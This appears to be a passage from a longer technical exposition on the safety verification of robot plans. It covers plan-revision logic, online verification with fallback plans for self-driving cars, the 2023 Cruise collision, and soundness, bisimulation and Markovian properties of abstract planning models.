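If a robot revises its plans according to fixed rules, a designer can try to verify all the possible revisions in advance. Alechina (2012), in *Reasoning about Plan Revision in Agent Programs*, presents a logic for this, developed with Logan, Dastani and Meyer. It applies to programs in 3APL, a language in which an agent has explicit beliefs, goals and plans. One kind of rule selects a plan for a goal. Another replaces a plan whose next step is impossible. For example, if a cleaning robot's normal way of moving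 to the next room fails, the robot can switch to a slower and more reliable one.

The logic extends dynamic logic, a standard tool for reasoning about programs. In dynamic logic, $[\rho]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true after every possible run of program $\rho$, and $\langle\rho\rangle\varphi$ means that it is true after at least one. These formulas describe what would happen if an agent carried out a plan, but they cannot express which plan the agent has adopted, and revision rules depend on that. Alechina and her colleagues add an operator meaning "the agent has plan $\pi$ for goal $\kappa$", and a marker for states in which the next step has failed. They then translate the agent's whole program, including its revision rules, into a single expression, and prove that it picks out exactly the paths that correspond to executions of the program. The designer verifies a safety property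 by proving that it follows from the initial conditions for all of these paths.

When an action achieves the goal of a plan, a 3APL agent discards the rest. Suppose the goal is "the soup is hot" and the last step is to turn off the burner. The agent drops that step as soon as the soup is hot, so the burner stays on. A proof attempt would expose the error, and the designer could add a rule that makes the agent turn off any burner it believes it has left on.

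The logic assumes that the agent's beliefs are always correct, that its actions always succeed, and that it finishes one plan before choosing another. The last assumption allows plan revision but excludes the case in which a new command interrupts the cooking.

### Staying safe while replanning

A robot has to do something while it looks for a new plan and checks it. A robot at the stove can stand still and watch the pan, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in every second it spends planning and checking.

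Checking decisions one by one can save time. Yang and Holvoet (2022), in *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS*, propose this for robots that use the Robot Operating System, a widely used software framework. Their checker would test each next state against the safety rules, using current information about the robot's beliefs and goals, without having to generate every state the robot might reach. They expect each test to take constant time. But a decision can pass this test and still leave the robot with no safe decision afterwards. For example, a car speeding towards a wall a metre away has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time.

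To rule this out, a robot can keep a *fallback*, an already checked sequence of actions that leads to a state where it can safely remain. Suppose the robot plans in short cycles. In cycle $k$, it carries out $p_k$, the first part of its intended plan. It has a fallback $f_k$ that starts where $p_k$ ends, and a checker has passed the two together. Meanwhile, the planner looks for a new first part $p_{k+1}$, which also starts where $p_k$ ends, and a new fallback $f_{k+1}$ to follow it. If the planner finds a pair that passes the check in time, the robot adopts that pair. Otherwise, the robot carries out $f_k$.

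*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains by induction why this keeps an automated car safe. The car must begin with a checked plan that ends in a safe state. In each later cycle, it either adopts a new plan of this kind or continues with the old one, so it always has one.

The argument does not depend on how good the planner is. A bad planner makes the robot use its fallback more often, but cannot make it carry out an unchecked plan. In the kitchen, the robot may set off for the door only if the trip and its fallback both pass the check. A plan to go to the hall and come back to turn off the burner fails, because the burner would be unattended in between. The robot therefore stays at the stove until its planner finds a plan that begins by turning the burner off.

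### What the fallback has to withstand

The induction requires the old fallback to remain safe even though the situation has changed since the check. A car cannot get this assurance by predicting what other drivers will probably do. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, instead compute every position that each road user could occupy at each moment. Let $O_{\text{car}}(t)$ be the area that the car may occupy at time $t$, allowing for errors in steering and sensing, and let $O_{\text{others}}(t)$ be the area that anyone else could occupy. The plan passes if

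$$O_{\text{car}}(t) \cap O_{\text{others}}(t) = \emptyset \quad \text{for all } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } t_h,$$

where $t_h$ is the time at which the plan ends.

The predicted areas grow quickly as the prediction extends further ahead, and can eventually block the whole road. Pek and colleagues therefore check only the first part of the intended route, together with a short fallback. They also assume that vehicles do not reverse in their lane or move into a lane for oncoming traffic, and that vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than 8 m/s². In the experiments, they assume that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s², although someone who suddenly starts to run can exceed that. If a driver breaks one of the traffic rules, the system stops assuming that this driver will obey it. This makes later checks more cautious, but the fallback already in memory passed its check on the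 assumption that the driver would obey the rule.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* uses a braking rate of 4 m/s² for its fallback, as a compromise between comfort and the risk of having to brake at all. At this rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres to stop. Braking twice as hard halves both numbers, so the system doesn't have to predict as far ahead and more plans pass, but passengers have a rougher ride whenever the car uses its fallback.

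The final state must also be safe to remain in. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff define a state as safe if a collision-free path leads from it to another safe state. Standing still is safe in a suitable area, but not on a railway crossing. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view. The car must also be able to carry out the fallback when its equipment fails, so Pek, Koschi and Althoff store the fallback in a separate memory that remains available if the main computer breaks down.

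### Results on the road

Testing cannot cover every situation in which a car might have to replan. Pek, Koschi and Althoff estimate that there are at least $10^{82}$ distinct traffic situations, even with only 20 possible values for each variable. They propose *online verification* instead, in which the car checks each plan just before using it. Althoff and Dolan demonstrated an early version in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University (*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, 2014). Their method guarantees safety only for the uncertainties and behaviour included in their model.

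Pek and Althoff later tested their method on a BMW 7-series. In some tests, random steering and acceleration commands replaced the planner. They also examined how often the system would intervene in recorded city traffic, and concluded that it could greatly reduce accidents without making the car overly cautious. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) took critical situations recorded on real streets and used a planner that was unaware of other traffic. The car still carried out only safe plans.

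"Safe" has a limited meaning in these results. The 2020 study aims for *legal safety*, which means that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. A legally safe car can still be in a collision that somebody else causes.

Other work tries to make the checks faster or less restrictive. The time needed for a check depends on how many road users are nearby, so *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (Gruber and Althoff) starts with a coarse model that gives a quick, cautious answer and refines it for as long as time allows. If time runs out, the car may reject a safe plan, but it does not accept an unsafe one. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes that the car learn the sets of other drivers' possible movements as it drives. Smaller sets leave the car more room, but the safety guarantee then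 depends on other drivers staying within the learned sets.

### The Cruise collision

A fallback can cause harm if the robot misunderstands its situation. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, and dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h.

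In January 2024, the law firm Quinn Emanuel published the report of its investigation for Cruise and General Motors, which included a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the taxi had detected the collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. The software was designed to move the car out of traffic after that kind of side impact. One camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not identify or track them as part of a person. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have realised that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

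In the terms of goal-driven autonomy, the taxi detected a discrepancy, explained it wrongly and formed a goal that suited the wrong explanation. Pulling over is often a good response to a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane endangers others. But with a person underneath the taxi, the only safe response was to stay still. Checking the new plan against the taxi's model of its surroundings would not have prevented the injury, because the model did not include the woman.

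Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed their software so that they would stay stopped after a collision like this one. In its recall notice, the company estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

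## What makes an abstract model sound?

Checking a plan protects people only if the model is sound, meaning roughly that it allows for everything that can really happen. The exact definition compares a detailed and a simplified description of the same system.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, with stairs at cell 9. Its action "forward" moves it two cells toward the stairs, or to cell 9 if fewer than two cells remain. It can also stand still. The safety constraint is that it must never reach the stairs.

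The robot's planning model groups the cells into four regions: Left, Middle, Right and Stairs. The abstraction function $h$ assigns each cell to its region, so $h(7)$ is Right. In the other direction, the set of concrete states behind an abstract state $\hat{s}$ is

$$\gamma(\hat{s}) = \{\,s : h(s) = \hat{s}\,\},$$

so $\gamma(\text{Right})$ is $\{6, 7, 8\}$. To find the abstract version of "forward", a designer moves the robot from every cell in a region and notes the regions where it ends up.

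| Region | Cells | Cells after "forward" | Abstract result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0, 1, 2 | 2, 3, 4 | {Left, Middle} |
| Middle | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 6, 7 | {Middle, Right} |
| Right | 6, 7, 8 | 8, 9, 9 | {Right, Stairs} |
| Stairs | 9 | 9 | {Stairs} |

Suppose the designer had tried "forward" in Right only from cell 6. The robot stopped at cell 8, which is still in Right, so the designer recorded that "forward" from Right leads to Right. The test was accurate, but a robot at cell 8 that relies on this model will fall down the stairs. The designer wrongly applied a fact about one cell to the whole region.

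Let $T(s,a)$ be the set of concrete states that can follow action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\hat{T}(\hat{s},a)$ be the set of abstract states that the model lists as possible results. The model is *sound* if every possible real starting state belongs to one of the model's starting states and, for every $s$ and $a$,

$$\text{if } s' \in T(s,a) \text{ then } h(s') \in \hat{T}(h(s),a).$$

An abstract model is sound if every real outcome is among the outcomes it predicts. The designer's model fails because "forward" from cell 8 leads to Stairs, which is not in the predicted set {Right}. The pizza kitchen's model fails in the same way because the only result it predicts for "move" leaves the book on the table.

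A sound model may list more outcomes than necessary. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) uses the term *minimal abstraction* for a model that lists only the necessary ones, like the table above.

### Why a safety proof carries over

An abstract state must count as unsafe if any concrete state it represents is unsafe. For example, if the stairs began at cell 8, all of Right would be unsafe. Suppose a checker has shown that a plan never reaches an unsafe abstract state, whichever of the listed outcomes occur. The plan may depend on which region the robot is in, but not on anything the model leaves out.

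Take any real execution of the plan, with actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$.

1. The state $h(s_0)$ is one of the model's starting states.
2. Each $s_{i+1}$ is in $T(s_i, a_{i+1})$, so by soundness $h(s_{i+1})$ is in $\hat{T}(h(s_i), a_{i+1})$. The sequence $h(s_0), \dots, h(s_n)$ is therefore one of the executions that the checker covered.
3. If some $s_i$ were unsafe, $h(s_i)$ would be an unsafe abstract state, and the checker has ruled that out.

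So the real execution is safe. The proof does not depend on the number of concrete states, which is why abstraction is useful for verification. Clarke and colleagues used abstraction to verify a circuit with more than $10^{1300}$ reachable states.

The proof covers only properties that are true in the abstract system. As Clarke and colleagues point out, a property that is false there may be true or false in the original. In the corridor, the checker forbids "forward" from Right because the result might be Stairs. This rule is correct for cells 7 and 8, but it also blocks a harmless move from cell 6.

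One remedy for false alarms is to refine the model. If the checker finds an abstract execution that ends in disaster, a program looks for a real execution that matches it. If there is none, the program splits an abstract state to remove the false alarm. Here it could split Right into {6} and {7, 8}. "Forward" from {6} then leads only to {7, 8}, so the checker allows that move but still forbids "forward" from {7, 8}.

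False alarms also build up over several steps. Two forward moves from cells 0, 1 and 2 take the robot to cells 4, 5 and 6, so two moves from Left end in Middle or Right. In the model, the first "forward" gives {Left, Middle}, and applying "forward" to both regions gives {Left, Middle, Right}, which wrongly includes Left. A robot still in Left after one move must have started at cell 0 and now be at cell 2, so its next move takes it to Middle. But the model records only the region, so its result also covers a robot at cell 0, which would still be in Left after moving.

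A third "forward" makes the difference much larger. The robot is certain to be in Right, at cell 6, 7 or 8, but the model lists all four regions, including Stairs, so the checker rejects a safe plan. *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (2026) describes a similar problem for robot arms, where the guarantee carries over when the abstract model matches the arm only approximately, but the planner becomes more cautious as the grid of abstract states gets coarser.

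### Completeness, precision and realism

An abstraction is *complete* if we can use it to confirm that every workable plan works. The corridor model is sound but incomplete. Moving forward three times from Left reaches Right without touching the stairs, but we cannot confirm this using the model.

If the robot could choose among the outcomes in the same table, the model would be complete. Every real execution has a matching execution in the model, so no workable plan would be lost. But the model would then imply that a robot at cell 8 could choose to stay in Right. For the model to be sound as a guarantee, the robot must choose only the action and be ready for any result the table lists for it.

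Abstract models that allow unworkable plans can still be useful to planners. ABSTRIPS, an early planner, created such models by ignoring some preconditions of actions, and used them to guide its search. The resulting plan needs checking at the detailed level before a robot acts on it.

Sound models can differ in *precision*. A model in which "forward" from Right leads to {Middle, Right, Stairs} is sound but less precise than one in which it leads to only {Right, Stairs}. The minimal abstraction is the most precise sound model for a given grouping of states, so a designer who wants more precision than this has to change the grouping.

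If a model includes probabilities, it has to allow the whole range from 0 to 1 for the chance that "forward" leads from Right to the stairs, because the chance is 0 from cell 6 and 1 from cells 7 and 8. Using two-thirds, because two of the three cells lead there, would assume that the robot is equally likely to be in each cell. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) uses models that allow a range of probabilities, from which an imaginary adversary chooses. A strategy that succeeds against every adversary also succeeds in the real system.

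*Realism* doesn't make a model sound. A simulator might reproduce the corridor's lighting and the temperature of the robot's motors, but always move the robot exactly two cells. If a wheel sometimes slips and the robot moves only one, the simulator is unsound. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) describes robot arms with deliberately simple equations, and adds enough uncertainty for the model's predictions to enclose every recorded measurement. This makes the model sound for the recorded behaviour, though the arm may do something new later.

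A more realistic simulator does not always make a robot perform better. *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (2026) cites an experiment in which navigation policies trained in a less detailed simulator transferred better to the real world, particularly when training time was limited.

### Simulation and bisimulation

A sound model *simulates* the real system, in the sense computer scientists use when comparing systems. This means that whenever the real system makes a move, the model can make a matching move, and the two end in states that match again. Matching states must agree on the facts of interest, such as whether the robot is on the stairs. This kind of simulation is unrelated to simulation in computer graphics or physics.

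*Bisimulation* also requires the reverse, that the system can match every move the model makes. The corridor model fails this test because it can go from Right to Stairs, while a robot at cell 6 cannot.

*Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking* (Grumberg, 2002) explains what each relation guarantees. If the model simulates the system, any property about *all* executions that is true in the model, such as "the robot never reaches the stairs", is also true in the system. If the two are bisimilar, they agree on every property that the temporal logic CTL\* can express, including properties about what can happen in *some* execution.

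A different grouping of the same corridor does give a bisimulation:

$$\{0\} \to \{1,2\} \to \{3,4\} \to \{5,6\} \to \{7,8\} \to \{9\}$$

"Forward" now takes the robot from every cell in a group to the same next group, so the model raises no false alarms. It needs only six abstract states. The groups correspond to the number of moves left before the stairs, which is the only thing about the robot's position that matters for this constraint.

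Whether the grouping is sound depends on what the robot can do. If an engineer adds an action that moves the robot one cell, that action takes the robot from cell 7 to cell 8, but from cell 8 to the stairs. The action then has two possible results from the group {7, 8}, so the grouping is no longer a bisimulation. New hardware or software can therefore invalidate an abstraction even if the building stays the same.

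For machines that move continuously, engineers often use a model that stays close to the system without matching it exactly. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (2026) applies this idea to a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers. The method starts with a safety condition for a much simpler object whose acceleration the controller can set directly. It then adds a margin to the condition and applies it to the full quadrotor. The paper proves that a suitable margin keeps the quadrotor safe.

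### Two theories of the same robot

In the corridor, "forward" is one action at both levels, but a single action in the task planner's model usually stands for a whole program. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024) define soundness and completeness for this case in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, developing an account they first published in 2017. They use the situation calculus, a logical language in which a situation is the history of actions so far. An action theory in this language contains the initial facts, the precondition of each action, and exactly when each predicate is true after an action.

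A *refinement mapping* translates the terms of a simplified, high-level theory into those of a detailed, low-level one, turning each predicate into a detailed condition and each action into a program. In one example, a shipment has to go from a warehouse to a café. It can take route A to a junction called L2, and then either route B or route C to the café.

| High level | Low level |
|---|---|
| Take route A | Take any available road to L1, then any available road to L2 |
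| Deliver the shipment | Unload it, then get a signature |
| The shipment is delivered | It is unloaded and signed for |
| The shipment has priority | It is an express shipment, or the weather is bad |

Route B passes through a place called L3. The low-level theory forbids going there in bad weather or with an express shipment, and the high-level theory has a simpler rule that priority shipments may not take route B.

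A theory can leave facts open, so many different worlds may fit it. A high-level world and a low-level world are bisimilar under the mapping if three conditions hold, both at the start and in every pair of matching situations that follows:

1. Each high-level predicate is true exactly when its translation is true.
2. If a high-level action is possible, its program can run to completion and end in a matching situation.
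3. If the program can run to completion, the high-level action is possible and ends in a matching situation.

The high-level theory is a sound abstraction if every world that fits the low-level theory has a bisimilar world that fits the high-level one. It is a complete abstraction if every world that fits the high-level theory has a bisimilar world that fits the low-level one.

Soundness makes high-level planning worthwhile. If the high-level theory implies that a plan is possible and achieves a goal, the low-level theory implies that some way of carrying out the plan achieves the translated goal. For the shipment, the high-level plan is to take route A, take route C and deliver. The robot can work out the details of each action separately, without going back to change an earlier choice, because all the ways of completing a high-level action have the same effect on the high-level predicates.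 But if the low-level theory leaves facts open, the right details may differ between possible worlds.

The shipment theory is sound but not complete. The low-level theory specifies that the shipment is express, while the high-level theory leaves its priority open. The high-level theory therefore allows for the use of route B, which the low-level theory rules out. Route B would have worked for an ordinary shipment in good weather, but the high-level theory could not have proved it. Adding the missing fact about priority and a full list of the routes makes the abstraction complete.

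This guarantee covers only the situations between high-level actions, which is its main gap for safety. Suppose the shipment must never pass through L1 because there is a school there. Every way of taking route A goes through L1, but the high-level plan appears to respect the constraint because the shipment is at the warehouse before the robot takes the route and at L2 afterwards. A constraint that must hold throughout a movement therefore needs its own check on the low-level program, or a high-level predicate that records what happened on the way.

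This definition of soundness is also stricter than the inclusion used for the corridor. It requires bisimulation, and in the basic account, each high-level action must have a single result in terms of the high-level predicates. No theory with only the four original regions could meet this requirement, because "forward" has different results in cells 6 and 8, which are both in Right. Banihashemi and colleagues suggest either using more abstract predicates or splitting the action into several. Merging Right with Stairs would remove that ambiguity, but the model could then no longer represent the danger. Dividing the corridor more finely, as the six groups do, is better for safety.

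*Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023), by the same researchers, extends the account to actions whose outcome the robot does not control. Each action consists of the robot's choice and a reaction from the environment, such as a tyre going flat. The corridor model still doesn't qualify, because the environment must be able to produce each listed reaction, and nothing can send a robot from cell 6 to the stairs in one move. Banihashemi and colleagues report that Cui and colleagues use weaker relations based on simulation, which can allow such extra outcomes.

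### Robots with unreliable sensors and wheels

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*, Hofmann (2023) extends the account to noisy robot programs, in joint work with Vaishak Belle. In the main example, a robot measures its distance from a wall by sonar. The reading is correct with probability 0.8, and one unit too high or too low with probability 0.1 each. When the robot tries to move one unit, it does so with probability 0.6, and moves one unit too far or not at all with probability 0.2 each.

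The high-level theory has no noise. It has three locations (near, middle and far) and an action for going to "near" or "far". The mapping turns "go to near" into a loop that measures the distance, then keeps moving and measuring until the robot is certain to be at most two units from the wall. In one sample run, going to the wall and back takes 17 noisy actions at the low level and two actions at the high level.

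The bisimulation has to match beliefs as well as facts, so a high-level statement must have the same probability at both levels. Hofmann proves that the abstraction in the example is both sound and complete. A designer still has to construct the mapping and the bisimulation by hand.

Even a sound and complete abstraction can leave out a danger if its predicates cannot express it. Suppose the robot is two units from the wall, but its last reading is also consistent with a distance of three. To make sure it is near, it tries to move one unit closer. With probability 0.2 it moves two units instead and hits the wall. In the high-level theory, the robot is "near" both before and after the collision. The proof is correct, but a designer who cares about collisions needs a separate predicate for touching the wall.

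### Why safety and reaching the goal need different guarantees

A model in which "forward" from any region can lead to any region is sound, since it cannot leave out a real outcome. But it is useless, because the checker would reject every plan that includes a move.

Extra outcomes can make a safe plan look unsafe, but they can't hide a real danger. They can also make a goal look reachable when it isn't. In the model that allows everything, one "forward" can take the robot from Left to Right, which is impossible from cells 0, 1 and 2. *Abstract Domains for Database Manipulating Processes* (2023) therefore associates reachability and safety with different kinds of bisimulation.

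A *weak* plan reaches the goal if conditions are favourable, and a *strong* plan reaches it whatever the environment does. In the 2023 extension's example, a driver's short route through a place with no spare tyre is a weak plan, because it fails if the car gets a flat tyre on the way there. A longer route through places with spares is a strong plan, because it works even if the car gets a flat. A robot that needs to be sure of reaching its goal needs a strong plan.

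The corridor shows that a model can be enough to prove that a robot is safe but not that it reaches its goal. Suppose the robot starts in Left, has to reach Right, and follows the rule "go forward until you are in Right, then stand still". In the minimal abstraction, "forward" leads to Stairs only from Right or from Stairs itself, so this rule is provably safe. But the model allows the robot to keep moving forward and stay in Left for ever, so it is not enough to prove that the robot arrives, although in reality the robot always does so within three moves.

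To guarantee that the robot reaches its goal, we also need to know that it can complete its actions. If a closed door makes "forward" impossible, $T(s, \text{forward})$ is empty and the soundness condition holds automatically, because there is no real outcome that could be missing from the model. Banihashemi and colleagues' theorem on strong plans therefore also requires that the robot can finish the program for each high-level action, however the environment reacts.

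For some robots, getting stuck is itself a safety problem. A robot that gets stuck in an empty corridor harms nobody, but one that gets stuck beside a lit burner may start a fire. Here the safety requirement is a goal, turning off the burner, so a model that includes every real outcome isn't enough to prove that the robot meets it. The robot must also be able to reach the knob and turn it.

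## Why do ordinary planning models fail to be sound?

The standard model of the blocks world is not sound. In this test problem, a robot must rearrange blocks on a table into given towers. In the model, a robot with an empty gripper can pick up any block that has nothing on top of it, and the only possible result is that the robot holds the block.

Srivastava illustrates the error with a crowded table where no block is on top of another. Every block satisfies the precondition, but the robot can grasp blocks only from the side, and its arm can't reach most of them without hitting something. If the robot tries anyway, it causes a collision, which the model does not list as a possible result.

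The missing precondition is hard to add because the standard predicates describe only which block is on which and what the gripper is holding. *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions* (Srivastava, Russell and Pinto, 2016) points out that the set of blocks in the way depends on the position of the robot's base, the exact position of the target block, the shapes of the arm and the block, the grasp, and the path of the arm.

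The model would be true of some very unusual robots. According to Srivastava, the gripper would have to be infinitely thin, to slip between neighbouring towers, or be an electromagnet hanging from the ceiling. In both cases the ceiling would have to be arbitrarily high and the table large enough for any number of blocks.

### When the result of an action depends on the past

To find out how such errors arise, Srivastava and colleagues start with a detailed model they assume is perfectly accurate, in which every action has one certain result. They then remove predicates from it and study the abstract model that remains. This setting favours ordinary planning models because it excludes noisy sensors, imprecise arms and mistakes about the world.

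As in the corridor, $h$ is the abstraction function and $\gamma(\hat{s})$ is the set of concrete states behind $\hat{s}$. The abstract version of an action $a$ lists every abstract state that can result:

$$\hat{a}(\hat{s}) = h(a(\gamma(\hat{s}))).$$

An abstraction is *Markovian* if, for every abstract state $\hat{s}$ and every sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_k$,

$$h(a_k(\dots a_1(\gamma(\hat{s})) \dots)) = \hat{a}_k(\dots \hat{a}_1(\hat{s}) \dots).$$

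The left side is the result of following the whole sequence in full detail and simplifying only at the end. The right side is the result of simplifying after every action, which discards any information about how the robot reached its present state. If the two sides are always equal, discarding that information doesn't change the predicted outcomes. The right side always includes every outcome on the left, so an abstraction can fail this test only by listing too many outcomes, as the corridor with four regions does after two moves.

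In the main example, a robot picks up a block at one location and places it at another. The detailed model has a predicate for whether the block is in the gripper. The "place" action moves the block if it is in the gripper and otherwise leaves it where it was. A designer might drop this predicate to make the model smaller.

| | After "pick up" | After "place" |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed model | The block is in the gripper | The block is at the new location |
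| Abstract model | The block may or may not be in the gripper | The block is at the new location or still at the old one |

Placing a block right after picking it up always moves it. The abstract model cannot predict this, because the abstract state after "pick up" also includes situations where the gripper isn't holding the block. The result of "place" depends on what the robot did before, so the abstraction is not Markovian.

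The standard blocks world has the same problem with obstructions. Srivastava explains that if the robot could reach a block at the start and has put nothing else on the table since, it can still reach that block. If it has put another block down, that one may be in the way. Whether "pick up" works therefore depends on details of the robot's earlier "place" actions that the standard predicates do not record.

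### What a designer can leave out

Srivastava and colleagues prove that an abstraction is Markovian if it keeps every predicate that appears in a precondition. Preconditions here must include the conditions attached to individual effects. For example, "place" moves a block only if the block is in the gripper.

If the abstraction keeps all these predicates, an action is possible either in all the concrete states behind an abstract state or in none of them. When it is possible, it makes the same changes in each, so the resulting concrete states all belong to the same abstract state. The robot can therefore take every step in the abstract model from any of the corresponding concrete states, and this remains true however many steps follow. The model and the system are thus bisimilar, in the sense used for the corridor.

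Under this theorem, a designer can remove very few variables. In the pizza kitchen, the only variable that no precondition mentions is whether the pizza is cooked, and that is part of the goal. For a real robot arm, the shape and position of everything nearby can determine whether a grasp succeeds, so the designer would have to keep all of those variables.

Keeping every precondition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, a designer can drop "the gripper is empty" if the model still records what the gripper is holding, since one follows from the other. To find an exact test, Srivastava and colleagues define the *non-Markovian residue*. Suppose the model lists $\hat{s}_2$ as a possible result of action $a$ in $\hat{s}_1$. The residue is the set of concrete states behind $\hat{s}_1$ from which this result is impossible:

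$$R = \{\,c \in \gamma(\hat{s}_1) : a(c) \notin \gamma(\hat{s}_2)\,\}.$$

In the gripper example, $\hat{s}_1$ is the abstract state after "pick up", $a$ is "place" and $\hat{s}_2$ is the state in which the block has not moved. The residue consists of the states in which the block is in the gripper. Picking up the block always leads to one of these states, so the model still includes a result that can no longer happen.

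Their theorem states that an abstraction is non-Markovian if and only if the robot can reach a residue. If the robot has reached one, the result $\hat{s}_2$ is impossible, but the model still includes it because it records only that the robot is somewhere in $\hat{s}_1$. Conversely, take the shortest sequence of actions for which the model includes an impossible outcome. The model's predictions were exact until the last action, so the robot can be in the abstract state $\hat{s}_1$ that gives rise to this outcome. But none of the concrete states in $\hat{s}_1$ that the robot can have reached leads to that outcome, so those states belong to a residue.

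The theorem needs a small correction. Srivastava and colleagues call a residue reachable only if some sequence of actions leads into it from *every* concrete state represented by some abstract state. The four-region corridor has no residue of this kind, although it is non-Markovian. Their proof establishes a slightly different condition, that at least one of the states the robot can reach is in $\hat{s}_1$ and none of them leads to $\hat{s}_2$. If we use this as the definition of "reachable", the theorem is true in both directions.

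### How the model becomes false

A non-Markovian abstraction can still be sound, since its only fault is to list outcomes that cannot happen. The unsoundness comes from writing it down in a standard planning language, where the effects of an action may depend only on the present abstract state. For the robot that no longer records what is in its gripper, a designer could try to describe "place" in three ways:

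| Description of "place" | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The block moves to the new location | False. The planner can "move" a block by placing it without ever picking it up |
| The block moves or stays where it is | True, but no plan is guaranteed to move a block |
| The block moves if the robot has just picked it up | True and useful, but the remaining predicates cannot express it |

These correspond to the kinds of failure that Srivastava and colleagues identify: the model gives incorrect solutions, has no solution, or cannot be expressed in the language. The blocks world is in the first row because it specifies a definite effect that is sometimes wrong.

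Moving it to the second row would not help much. If every "place" action might obstruct any other block, each block the robot moves aside could obstruct another. The robot could never be certain of clearing a path, so no plan would be guaranteed to succeed, even on a table with plenty of room.

In *Combined Task and Motion Planning as Classical AI Planning*, Ferrer-Mestres, Francès and Geffner (2017) support the claim about expressiveness. They found no compact way to state in PDDL that physical objects must not overlap. They consider classical planners fast enough for combined task and motion planning, and think the approach has been neglected because of the languages that planners support.

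### Would probabilities solve the problem?

A robot may plan an action it can't carry out even if its model includes the chance that actions fail. In a 2015 version of their paper, Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a robot that empties a dishwasher. Its model records the position of each dish on a three-dimensional grid and includes noise in the robot's cameras and movements. The best strategy in this model may still be to pick up a plate that the arm can't reach because a spatula is in the way. The designer could respond by adding every possible result of reaching for a plate to the model, each with its own probability.

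The first difficulty is finding these results. The model leaves out the shapes of the dishes and the path and speed of the arm, so the designer has to consider every result that any combination of these could produce. As the 2015 paper notes, the planner would have to allow for fragments of dishes scattering across the kitchen every time the robot moves its arm. In the blocks world, the robot could knock over any subset of the movable objects in the room. With 20 objects, there are $2^{20}$ subsets, or just over a million, without counting the different places each object could land.

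Srivastava also objects that a probabilistic model leads a robot to reject plans that would work. Suppose ten blocks are on a table and the arm can reach two of them. A model that does not record which two might give every attempt a 0.2 chance of success. A plan to move both reachable blocks then has only a $0.2^2 = 0.04$ chance of success, so a robot that requires 95% confidence would reject it, even though a motion planner could show that both movements are possible.

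For the other eight blocks, the same model is too optimistic. If it treats attempts as independent, the predicted probability that at least one of ten attempts at a block succeeds is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. The real arm fails every time because the obstacle is still there. The probabilities describe the designer's ignorance of the table, but the planner treats them as if they described chance events.

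*Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains* (Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling, 2011) describes a way to avoid listing every outcome. Its simulated blocks world has realistic physics and an unreliable gripper. Each rule in the model lists a few common outcomes, plus a "noise" outcome that stands for anything too rare or complicated to describe, such as a tower collapsing.

This works well if the aim is to reach a goal most of the time. It helps less with a safety constraint, because many harmful results are in the noise. If the planner assumes noise can break the constraint, it has to reject any action with a noise outcome. If it ignores the noise, the model is no longer sound.

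Some probabilistic abstractions do come with guarantees. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, every strategy for the abstract model has a near-optimal counterpart in the detailed system. Roughly, the results the model predicts for a group of concrete states must be achievable from every state where the robot can enter the group. A blocks-world model that leaves out obstructions would not meet this condition, since the predicted grasp is impossible from some arrangements of the table. The guarantee also covers only a strategy's average value, so it does not rule out any particular accident.

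### Would more detail solve it?

The alternative is to add the missing geometry to the model. Srivastava and colleagues describe a blocks world with a predicate that is true if putting one block in a given place and orientation would stop the gripper from reaching another block somewhere else. With ten differently shaped blocks, 100 places and eight orientations, this predicate has about seven million instances, and each requires a geometric calculation. Even this grid is coarse, because a real arm can put a block down in a continuous range of positions.

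Srivastava objects that extra detail makes planning harder, as it did in the pizza kitchen. The low-level problem is hard even by itself. Garrett and colleagues note that motion planning is PSPACE-hard. Yang, Garrett and colleagues (2022) report in *Sequence-Based Plan Feasibility Prediction for Efficient Task and Motion Planning* that deciding whether a robot can carry out a given sequence of high-level actions is NP-hard.

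Yang and colleagues argue that a few simple geometric predicates, such as "the sink is reachable" or "the door is open", are not enough, because real sinks can be partly full, real doors can be half open, and the robot may have to open several doors before it can reach an object.

But adding geometry is sometimes practical, even though the 2015 paper warned that two-dimensional problems can already produce state spaces too large to express or solve. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues planned how a simulated two-armed robot could rearrange tens of objects with one arm. Before planning, their system computes one network of positions for the robot's base and another for its arm, each with hundreds of positions. It also builds tables of which arm movements would hit an object at which location. The planner then looks up collisions in these tables.

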